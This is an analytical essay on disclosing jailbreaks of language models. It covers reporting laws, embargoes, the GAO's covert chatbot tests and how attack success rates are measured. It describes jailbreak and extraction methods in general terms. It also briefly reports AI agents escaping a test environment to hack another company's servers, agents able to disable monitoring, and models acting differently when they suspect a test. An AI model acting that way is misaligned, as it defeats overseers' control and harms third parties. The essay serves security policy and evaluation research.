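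The main new requirement in Illinois is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028. Law firms disagree about how much of it the public will see. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a duty to post both a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only publishing the summary and giving the report to the state on request. The difference is large for anyone hoping to learn about attacks, because a high-level summary need not mention any.

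| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Mainly large developers, defined by revenue | Mainly large developers |
| Adversarial testing | Required, with records | Only as the lab's own framework promises | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
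| Who receives incident reports | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| What the public gets | Summaries, under the code | Framework and a report on each model | As in California | As in California, plus at least an audit summary |
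| Permitted redactions | Details that would weaken safeguards; commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | As in California | Much the same grounds |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, including for a missed audit |
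| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 2027, audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. A lab with $20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for one unreported incident.

Congress may yet replace some of these state laws, but as of late November 2026 no federal statute overrode them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including incident reporting, although one of its sponsors proposed on 19 November letting stricter state laws stand. The bill's July text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), would make stolen weights and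 loss of control reportable even if nobody is injured, but not a jailbreak in itself.

California may also tighten its own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight and minimum safety standards on 18 November, but the proposal is not yet law (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 creates no duty to report anything, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside these laws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks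 the findings and helps to distribute patches. The government launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and it was already receiving reports by then, according to the White House (2026).

The order concerns flaws in software and doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model found a new flaw in a web browser, the lab could report the browser flaw to Gold Eagle without disclosing the jailbreak. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, said that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing channels for reporting incidents. The alert advised companies to check whether a 2015 law would shield them from liability for what they shared, because the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

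The order also invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and specifies that this part doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 under export law. Labs deciding whether to volunteer a finding will have noticed that a voluntary scheme doesn't limit the government's other powers.

### A jailbreak fixed within a week

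Suppose a large lab's own red team finds a universal jailbreak in March 2028, in a model already on sale in Europe and the United States. Engineers block it seven days later and confirm from the logs that nobody else used it. Suppose also that none of these laws has been amended or repealed.

In Europe, the lab must document the finding as part of its adversarial testing. It has no serious incident to report, because nothing serious happened. If it has signed the code, it must also consider whether the jailbreak undermines its explanation of why the model's risks are acceptable. If that explanation relied on the safeguards, a universal jailbreak surely undermined it for a week, and the lab should send the AI Office an updated report. The lab could argue that its fix restored the safeguards before any update was due. Either way, the office could ask for the records.

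California doesn't require the lab to report the jailbreak to the state, because none of the four kinds of reportable incident has occurred. The weights are safe, nobody is hurt, the lab hasn't lost control of the model, and the deception was by a person, not the model. The lab also sends the state a summary of catastrophic risks every three months, but the summary covers only the lab's internal use of models. The lab doesn't have to tell the public about the jailbreak unless its framework promises to.

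For the same reasons, neither New York nor Illinois would require a report. An Illinois auditor might still come across the jailbreak, because auditors assess internal controls as well as compliance. They could reasonably ask how the lab had handled its most serious findings that year.

A lab may stay silent about an attack, but SB 53 forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A system card that falsely claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak could break this rule. A lab could also violate SB 53 by breaking a commitment in its framework. Anthropic has said publicly that it will notify governments of significant jailbreaks, but SB 53 would penalise it for failing to do so only if its framework contained the same commitment.

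Suppose that, before the lab fixes the jailbreak, a criminal uses it to disable a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. A lab that follows the European code would have to report within ten days because of the death, or within two if the disruption were irreversible. On a plain reading, SB 53 would still not require a report. One death is well below the catastrophic threshold, and the attack wouldn't count as an unsupervised cyberattack because a criminal directing the model is a kind of human oversight.

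### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The main argument for making labs report is that candid labs look worse than silent ones, and would be at less of a disadvantage if all of them had to report. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reports had to be mandatory and standardised. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Confidential reports also spare a lab some embarrassment in front of customers, but there are so few frontier developers that people will probably guess which one an anonymous summary describes.

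A duty to report does not make labs search equally hard for jailbreaks. If every lab had to report each serious jailbreak it found, the lab with the best red team would file the most reports and attract the most attention. A rival could avoid searching, or avoid writing down what it found, for fear of both a lawsuit and a 72-hour reporting deadline.

This objection is much weaker against existing laws. A death or a stolen model comes to light whether or not the lab ran many tests, so a lab can't avoid most incident reports by testing less. But this is because legislators left out nearly everything that red teams find. A law that covered internal jailbreaks would need something like Europe's duty to test, or a lab could comply by not looking for them.

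Little direct evidence from AI supports either side. The best evidence that compulsory disclosure helps comes from American laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent on average. Short and Toffel studied a US programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations. They found that factories were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Neither study measured whether companies stopped looking for problems, which is the main worry about AI labs.

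SB 53 offers confidentiality but no immunity, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why that might matter to a lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. This was an incident rather than an attack on OpenAI's model, but the same lawyers would advise on both. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Rubio-Licht describes the two main claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, so a lab can end up in court over its silence even where no reporting statute applies.

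According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general also uses OpenAI's own publications against it, citing the company's report that its internal agents could disable monitoring and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that every major lab faces the same problem. No court has ruled on these claims, but a cautious lawyer at another lab could read the complaint both as a warning against hiding things from regulators and as a reason to publish fewer papers like the ones it cites.

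California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027. It may well show very few, but jailbreaks don't count as incidents, so readers will learn almost nothing from a low number about how many jailbreaks the labs have found.

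## Whom to tell first and how much to print

The law leaves a lab largely free to decide whom to tell about a jailbreak that nobody has misused. Recipients need different information. Another lab needs enough detail about the method to test its own models. A government needs to know what an attacker could do with the jailbreak, and a customer mainly needs to know that a safeguard failed and whether it works again. A lab can therefore give some recipients the full details early and send others an outline later.

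### Notice to other labs

In 2023 Anthropic proposed a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks they had found and ways to reduce them. *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* compared this with coordinated disclosure in software and announced that Anthropic was already piloting the process with other, unnamed labs. Anthropic conceded that nobody yet knew the best way to do this, and promised to share what it learned with governments and other labs.

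*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, April 2024) describes a technique that worked on Anthropic's models and on those of other companies. Anthropic says it briefed other developers before publishing and had mitigations running on its own systems by the time the work came out. In one case, a mitigation cut the attack's success rate from 61 per cent to 2 per cent. Competitors had a chance to test their models before the method became public only because Anthropic chose to contact them.

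The Frontier Model Forum set up a permanent arrangement for this kind of exchange with an agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the member firms signed it, after the Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Sharing is voluntary, so a firm that finds a jailbreak affecting its competitors doesn't have to tell them.

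The agreement also leaves out some important developers. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and no Chinese lab is either. News of a jailbreak that also worked on Grok could therefore reach all six members but not SpaceXAI, unless one of them told SpaceXAI directly.

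The public knows very little about how much the members share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, written about a year after the agreement, describes an established system for exchanging information on risks including chemical, biological and advanced cyber threats. That shows a channel exists, but members may share very little through it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to share jailbreak data and fixes routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. Publishing a yearly count of the jailbreaks shared, with the typical time to a fix, would give attackers almost no useful information.

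Firms have a reason to share less than they should, because warning a competitor also reveals a weakness in their own model. In a May brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage firms to share, which suggests it did not think the existing ones were enough.

### Notice to governments

The same brief describes how a developer might tell an agency about preliminary findings from its own red-teaming. The exchange can be informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. This lets a lab raise a concern before it has finished grading the attack. But after the Fable 5 suspension, a lab may fear that officials will act on a finding it has only partly checked, and an informal conversation leaves no public record of the warning.

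Governments also learn of attacks through their own testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with the labs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its biological safeguards. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to restructure its safeguards.

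These accounts are the best public evidence that labs and institutes exchange attack findings. However, the labs chose what to disclose, and they mostly described problems they had already dealt with. Readers can't tell from the accounts how many reports a lab disputed or left unfixed.

Google DeepMind's Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since November 2023. The agreement they announced in December 2025 added shared access to models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications. They do not explain how either side would pass on a newly found attack, or who would decide whether to publish it if the institute wanted to and the company did not.

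### Two embargoes on production models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how researchers can run an embargo when a company's live product is vulnerable. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They report that they discovered the flaw on 11 July and told OpenAI on 30 August. They published on 28 November, 90 days after giving notice, following the usual deadline for disclosing software flaws. They also shared their findings with the developers of the open models they had studied.

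The researchers had known about the flaw for 50 days before OpenAI did, so the deadline was less cautious than it looks. Some of that time probably went into confirming the result. A lab that found such a flaw in its own model could start fixing it at once, so when an outside researcher finds the flaw, users are usually exposed for longer than the embargo lasts.

The authors printed the working prompt and samples of the output, with personal details blacked out. They also warned that blocking an exploit doesn't fix the underlying flaw. A company can easily stop its chatbot from answering one kind of request, but the model will still have memorised the text. The following week, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was treating requests like the published one as possible violations of its terms of use, which is a way of blocking the exploit.

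The second attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), recovered a small part of the weights of two OpenAI models and one figure about the size of a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, because a variant of the attack might work on them. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper as a good example of coordinated disclosure because it came out only after OpenAI had responded and reduced the risk. The end date of the 2023 embargo, by contrast, did not depend on OpenAI fixing anything.

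Carlini and colleagues published the method in full but left out the stolen weights and, at OpenAI's request, the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Publishing the size would not have harmed the public, so withholding it protected only a trade secret, and readers could judge the method without it. The secret lasted a few days, until Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California published a similar attack with their own estimate of the size.

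Google DeepMind staff worked on both papers, even though the lab reportedly blocked another one on flaws in ChatGPT.

### What most language-security papers do

Few researchers report taking this much care. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and similar systems, published from 2019 to 2024 in the main archive for computational linguistics. None reported coordinated disclosure. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and only 37 per cent mentioned possible misuse of the work. Thirty-six per cent had no usable code, in some cases because the link was broken or the folder was empty.

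Some authors may have warned a company without saying so in their paper. Many also had no obvious company to warn, because they were studying models they had trained themselves or older open models such as Google's BERT. The survey left out preprints, where many attacks first appear, and security conferences, where disclosure may be more common. But even the authors who worked with newer proprietary models, such as OpenAI's, did not clearly state whether they had told the company. If the 80 papers were a random sample, finding no declarations would suggest that fewer than about 4 per cent of such papers contain one. That figure is only a rough guide, because Lent and colleagues used keyword searches.

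One recommendation is to contact affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and to say so in the paper. This is harder when an attack is tested on many models, as reviewers prefer, because the team has to contact each developer separately and may have to meet different deadlines.

Waiting to warn the company until the paper is under review can also create a conflict for a reviewer. Kohno and colleagues (2023), whom the survey cites, imagine a reviewer who works for the company whose software an anonymous paper attacks. The reviewer must either break the confidentiality of the review or leave the company's users exposed. The reviewer would not face this choice if the authors had warned the company before submitting the paper.

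Lent and colleagues also advise researchers to ask whether they should publish at all if they think their code is too dangerous to release. The answer will often be yes, because a researcher can leave out the code and still publish a good deal that others can use.

### What each level of detail gives away

A lab can publish a result at roughly six levels of detail, from least to most revealing:

| What the lab prints | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
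|---|---|---|
| That an attack exists | Customers and regulators know a safeguard failed | Very little, if they already assume jailbreaks exist |
| The class of attack | Other labs know what to test for | A direction in which to search |
| Aggregate success rates | Outsiders can compare tests and judge a fix | Possibly, which model or subject is weakest |
| The method | Researchers can reproduce the attack and design defences | Skilled attackers can rebuild it |
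| Working prompts | Labs can check at once whether their models are affected | Anyone can copy them until somebody blocks them |
| Harmful outputs | Experts can check how dangerous the result was | The dangerous information itself, with no jailbreak needed |

The order is only approximate, and how much the figures help attackers depends largely on how finely the lab breaks them down. If a lab reports that an attack succeeded on 8 per cent of all requests, attackers learn almost nothing. If it reports 1 per cent for malware and 40 per cent for explosives, they know where to try first. The lab could give the full breakdown to other labs and government testers, and publish only the overall rate until it has strengthened the weak area.

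Once a lab has blocked a jailbreak, the original prompt is much less useful to attackers, unless a variant still works or another company's model is still vulnerable to it. Accurate instructions for making a weapon, however, are as dangerous after the fix as before. An embargo therefore makes sense for prompts, but a lab should normally keep harmful outputs private for good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are stricter about prompts and would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts as well as outputs, provided researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay.

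Lent and colleagues make a good case for publishing more than that. Criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from a description, while busy defenders may not test for it unless somebody gives them working code. But they also cite the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. If that also happens with jailbreaks, a lab that publishes a prompt before its fix is ready gives defenders almost no time. Sending the prompt privately to the defenders who need it avoids much of this problem, though it leaves out defenders the lab doesn't know about.

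### The GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for the US Congress, had to make these choices about four companies' products at once. In spring 2026 its investigators tested whether Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would help somebody plan a violent attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to an economic-damage scenario, and labelled them A to D. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. Experts helped them check that the information was sound.

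FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the companies did not know the tests were happening. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. He thought staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

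When the GAO published its report on 18 November, it withheld the prompts, the details of how it had bypassed the safeguards, and which chatbot had produced which plan. It was worried that others could repeat the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. It did describe the general kinds of jailbreak, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* notes, and summarised the outputs with some details removed. It ran only one test per chatbot, which was too few to give a meaningful success rate.

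Readers still learned that an investigator with no commercial interest in the result had defeated the safeguards of four leading products using techniques that were already well known. They could also read the companies' replies, which the GAO printed with its report.

Withholding the chatbots' names probably did little for public safety, because a reader who knows that all four failed doesn't need to know which was which. The better reason to withhold the names is that publishing them would have invited an unfair ranking. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, Anthropic argued that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons, and the GAO agreed.

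Anonymity made it harder to hold each company to account, though. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Customers might reasonably want to know which company did what, even if the tests could not show whose model was safest.

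Without the prompts, outsiders also can't tell how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators combined its answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated these contributions. The GAO replied that its methodology section gave more information, and that ChatGPT had in the end supplied material somebody could use in an attack. OpenAI's complaint and the GAO's reply could both be right.

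Anthropic's other main objection was that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and printing every prompt would not have answered it. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but claims that the chatbots could turn it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. The GAO later accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The capability gain in these tests therefore remains unknown.

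The companies needed more detail than the public did. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that in October Anthropic asked the GAO for anything further it could share "so that we can reproduce the results". OpenAI evidently already had much of the record, because it reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies and said that Astra refused the requests behind all three, but nobody has independently checked this.

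It was sensible to withhold the prompts from the public, but a developer that didn't receive them would have to guess what to fix. The tests were at least five months old when the report came out, and all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Like an embargo, the delay gave the companies some time to improve their products before publication. But a company that hadn't received the prompts could not have confirmed that its improvements stopped these particular attacks.

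### When publishing helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the most useful general account of this decision. It examines when publishing AI research does more to prevent misuse than to assist it. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have got the knowledge otherwise and if they can understand and apply it. It helps defenders more if it brings much extra effort to finding a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it.

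They argued that software security had given AI researchers too favourable a view of publication. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because developers can send users a patch. Some misuses of AI may have no such fix. If a paper makes convincing fake text easier to produce, for example, no patch can stop people from believing it.

Immediate publication reduces misuse only if it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 attackers would use a jailbreak each month if the lab kept quiet, and 100 would if it published the prompt. If the fix would take six months without public pressure and one month with it, silence leads to 20 × 6 = 120 attacker-months of misuse and publication to 100 × 1 = 100, so publication is slightly better. If the fix took two months even under pressure, publication would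 lead to 200 attacker-months, which is much worse than silence.

Telling the lab privately would usually be better than either. If that gets the jailbreak fixed in one month without adding any attackers, the total falls to 20. But the lab may not hurry if nobody is watching, so software researchers attach a deadline to their private reports. For the same reason, a lab that finds the jailbreak itself should set its engineers a date for the fix and tell somebody outside the team the date.

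By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, a jailbreak of a large chatbot is closer to a software flaw than to fake text, because a fix can reach every user at once. This favours publishing the method after a fix, though less so for models that people download. Another of their criteria, whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, also favours publishing methods that combine well-known tricks.

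### Whether labs can fix jailbreaks quickly

The most disputed criterion is whether a solution is available. Google thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, so it considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool and relies instead on the feedback options inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think labs can usually fix jailbreaks sooner. They tried these feedback options and found that users could complain about a particular answer but not explain the method that produced it.

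Labs can fix a particular jailbreak quickly, as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique. Effort also seems to matter, since the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite found large numbers of universal jailbreaks in only two of four leading models.

But a lab can fix every jailbreak people report and still have others left to find. The GAO's investigators got past four companies' safeguards with common techniques that the companies had good reason to expect. Lent and colleagues share Lohn and Hoffman's concern about the cost of retraining, which supports Google on this point. Google is probably right that making models generally resistant to jailbreaks will take years, though most individual reports probably need not wait that long, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue.

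An embargo should last only as long as the lab needs to fix the reported attack. A lab can reasonably ask for silence until it has blocked that jailbreak and its obvious variants. If it asked for silence until its models resisted jailbreaks in general, the embargo might never end.

Even if Google were right about individual jailbreaks too, it would have reasons to accept reports. A company that can't yet block a jailbreak can search its logs for people using it, close their accounts and warn other labs. Without a fix, the company would have reason to keep the prompt private for longer, but its customers would have more need to know about the problem. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The collection's creators took it offline, but that didn't fix the models that companies had already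 trained on it. Those companies had to decide whether to retrain their models or accept the risk, which they could do only because somebody had told them about the material.

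## Reporting the numbers without understating them

A lab that keeps a jailbreak's prompts private can still publish how often the attack worked. Readers then have to rely on a percentage that depends heavily on how the lab chose to test the model. The school's homework tutor, for example, had an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. The rate might have been 15 per cent with cleverer pupils, or zero if the test had consisted of 200 blunt demands for finished answers. Each figure would be honest, so a school could make its tutor look safe by choosing a test with weak attacks.

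### What a success rate depends on

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They liken many comparisons in jailbreak research to the mistake of calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

How many weaknesses testers find in a model depends on their access and skill. Someone with the model's weights can search in ways that someone who sees only its replies cannot. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold for some models. A system card that says "external experts" tested a model should therefore describe what access they had and how long they spent.

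The attacks may be fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, the lab runs a set of prompts written earlier, often for a different model. This takes little work and shows whether an old weakness has come back. But a lab can learn to block every prompt in the set without making its model any harder to attack in new ways. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until something works, as a real attacker would.

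The choice of requests can greatly change the result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper about filters for its models, reports two tests of how often attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone. The rate was about 14 per cent on prompts sampled from a bug bounty and 86 per cent on a set of synthetic jailbreaks. The bounty hunters had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so many answers contained little harmful content. For the synthetic test, the team also removed any prompt that failed against a model with no safety training, and used different grading rules and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With classifiers added, the rates fell to 0.5 and 4.4 per cent. The classifiers cut the rate by a broadly similar factor in both tests, but a reader shown only the 0.5 would think much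 better of them than one shown only the 4.4.

Badly chosen requests can also make a model look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A lab could also make its model look safer than it is by padding the test with requests so crude that the model always refuses them. If 90 of 100 requests are like this and attacks succeed on 40 per cent of the other ten, the reported success rate is only 4 per cent.

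Somebody also has to judge whether each reply counts as a success, and labs usually give this job to another language model. Let *r* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

*h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally weak models look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, so the reported rates average 46 and 60 per cent. When the true rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real successes. If the true rate is 2 per cent and the judge catches every success but miscounts 3 per cent of failures, the reported rate would be about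 5 per cent. With a judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half the successes, it would be 1 per cent.

A worse problem arises when the model that grades replies resembles the defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a developer could use the same model to filter replies and to grade them. Any harmful reply that got past the filter would also get past the grader, so the defence would get a perfect score however poor it was. People checking a random sample of replies would catch this, provided they knew enough about the subject to recognise a dangerous answer.

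Readers also need to know which safeguards were on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in the company's products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often in those tests than any other model Anthropic evaluated. This result is useful and unflattering, although it probably overstates what an attacker could do with the product. Testing only the product would hide how much depends on the safeguards. A lab can publish both figures. It can also include the model version and test date, since Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without telling anyone.

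Models may also behave differently when they detect a possible test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more often when it detects a possible test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

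### One attempt or many

A rate per attempt means little until a reader knows how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
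| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 392 | 98% |

If two labs had equally secure models, one could report that attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time and the other that attackers break 63 per cent of requests within 100 tries. The first figure matters more if the lab bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, but it is badly misleading if an attacker can keep trying.

The last row of the table comes from a comparison that made an attack look stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreaking method and 31 per cent for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 replies per request with the new method and kept the most promising, but took only one reply with the old. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, with the randomness of its replies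 turned up, and got it to comply with 83 per cent of them. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods on that model, although it used a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Labs have some reason to complain about inflated attack figures, but anyone who reports single attempts at a product that allows hundreds understates how often attacks can succeed.

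An average success rate can also hide how successes are spread across requests. Suppose a lab tries 100 forbidden requests once each and one succeeds. If every request has a 1 per cent chance of working, trying each one 100 times would succeed on about 63 of them. If one request always works and the others never do, the same number of tries would still succeed on only one. The lab has to repeat the requests to tell these cases apart. In tests on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that making replies more random barely changed the success rate for single attempts over most of the range, but attackers with 49 attempts succeeded on more requests because the chances of success were spread more widely.

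The formula also holds only if the attacker learns nothing from failure. A real attacker reads the refusal, works out which words triggered it and tries something else, so the chance of success tends to rise. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and doubles after every 20 failures. After 60 attempts, the attacker has about a 76 per cent chance of having succeeded, compared with 45 per cent if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance. Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If a filter always blocks a particular prompt, sending it 1,000 times is no better than sending it once, and a lab that counted all 1,000 as failed attacks would report a meaninglessly low success rate.

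### What zero successes can prove

An attack that fails in all of 300 independent trials could still have a true success rate of about 1 per cent. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, a tester would see 300 failures in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so at 95 per cent confidence the tester can rule out only higher rates. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. It is nearly 10 per cent after 30 trials with no successes, and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

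The same arithmetic applies to claims about fixes. Anthropic, for example, said that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks a technique over 99 per cent of the time. To support such a claim at 95 per cent confidence, a lab would need roughly 300 test cases with no failures. If it tried only 100 cases and blocked them all, the true rate could be as low as 97 per cent.

Trials by the same person are not independent. If three testers make 100 attempts each and all fail, the lab has 300 failures but has learned about only three people. If each person counts as one trial, the result is compatible with up to 63 per cent of similar testers succeeding. The lab therefore needs to report the number of testers as well as the number of prompts. Even with a large group, the lab can't set an upper limit on what a better attacker would achieve, because the calculation assumes that future attackers resemble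 the testers.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic's early 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers is a good case for applying these rules because the company published far more detail than most and then let the public attack the system. To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate examples from it. The output classifier scores a reply as Claude writes it, so it can stop the reply partway through.

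Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. They estimate that 183 of these were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months and could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers told them how the system was built and usually gave them feedback and a second try.

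Of 113 reports, none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report contained answers to more than five. Even when they combined all of each participant's reports, the best participant reached only six at this stricter standard.

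The headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious, since the team's central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. However, the team calibrated these estimates with participants' own reports of their hours, and acknowledges that they may be too high. At 3,000 hours, the active participants averaged about 16 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

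One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a deployment error that let participants see up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged a reply. They explained this in a footnote and did not count it against the classifiers. That was fair in a paper about classifiers, but a system card for a finished product should count such a failure as a success for the attacker, because an attacker does not care which component failed.

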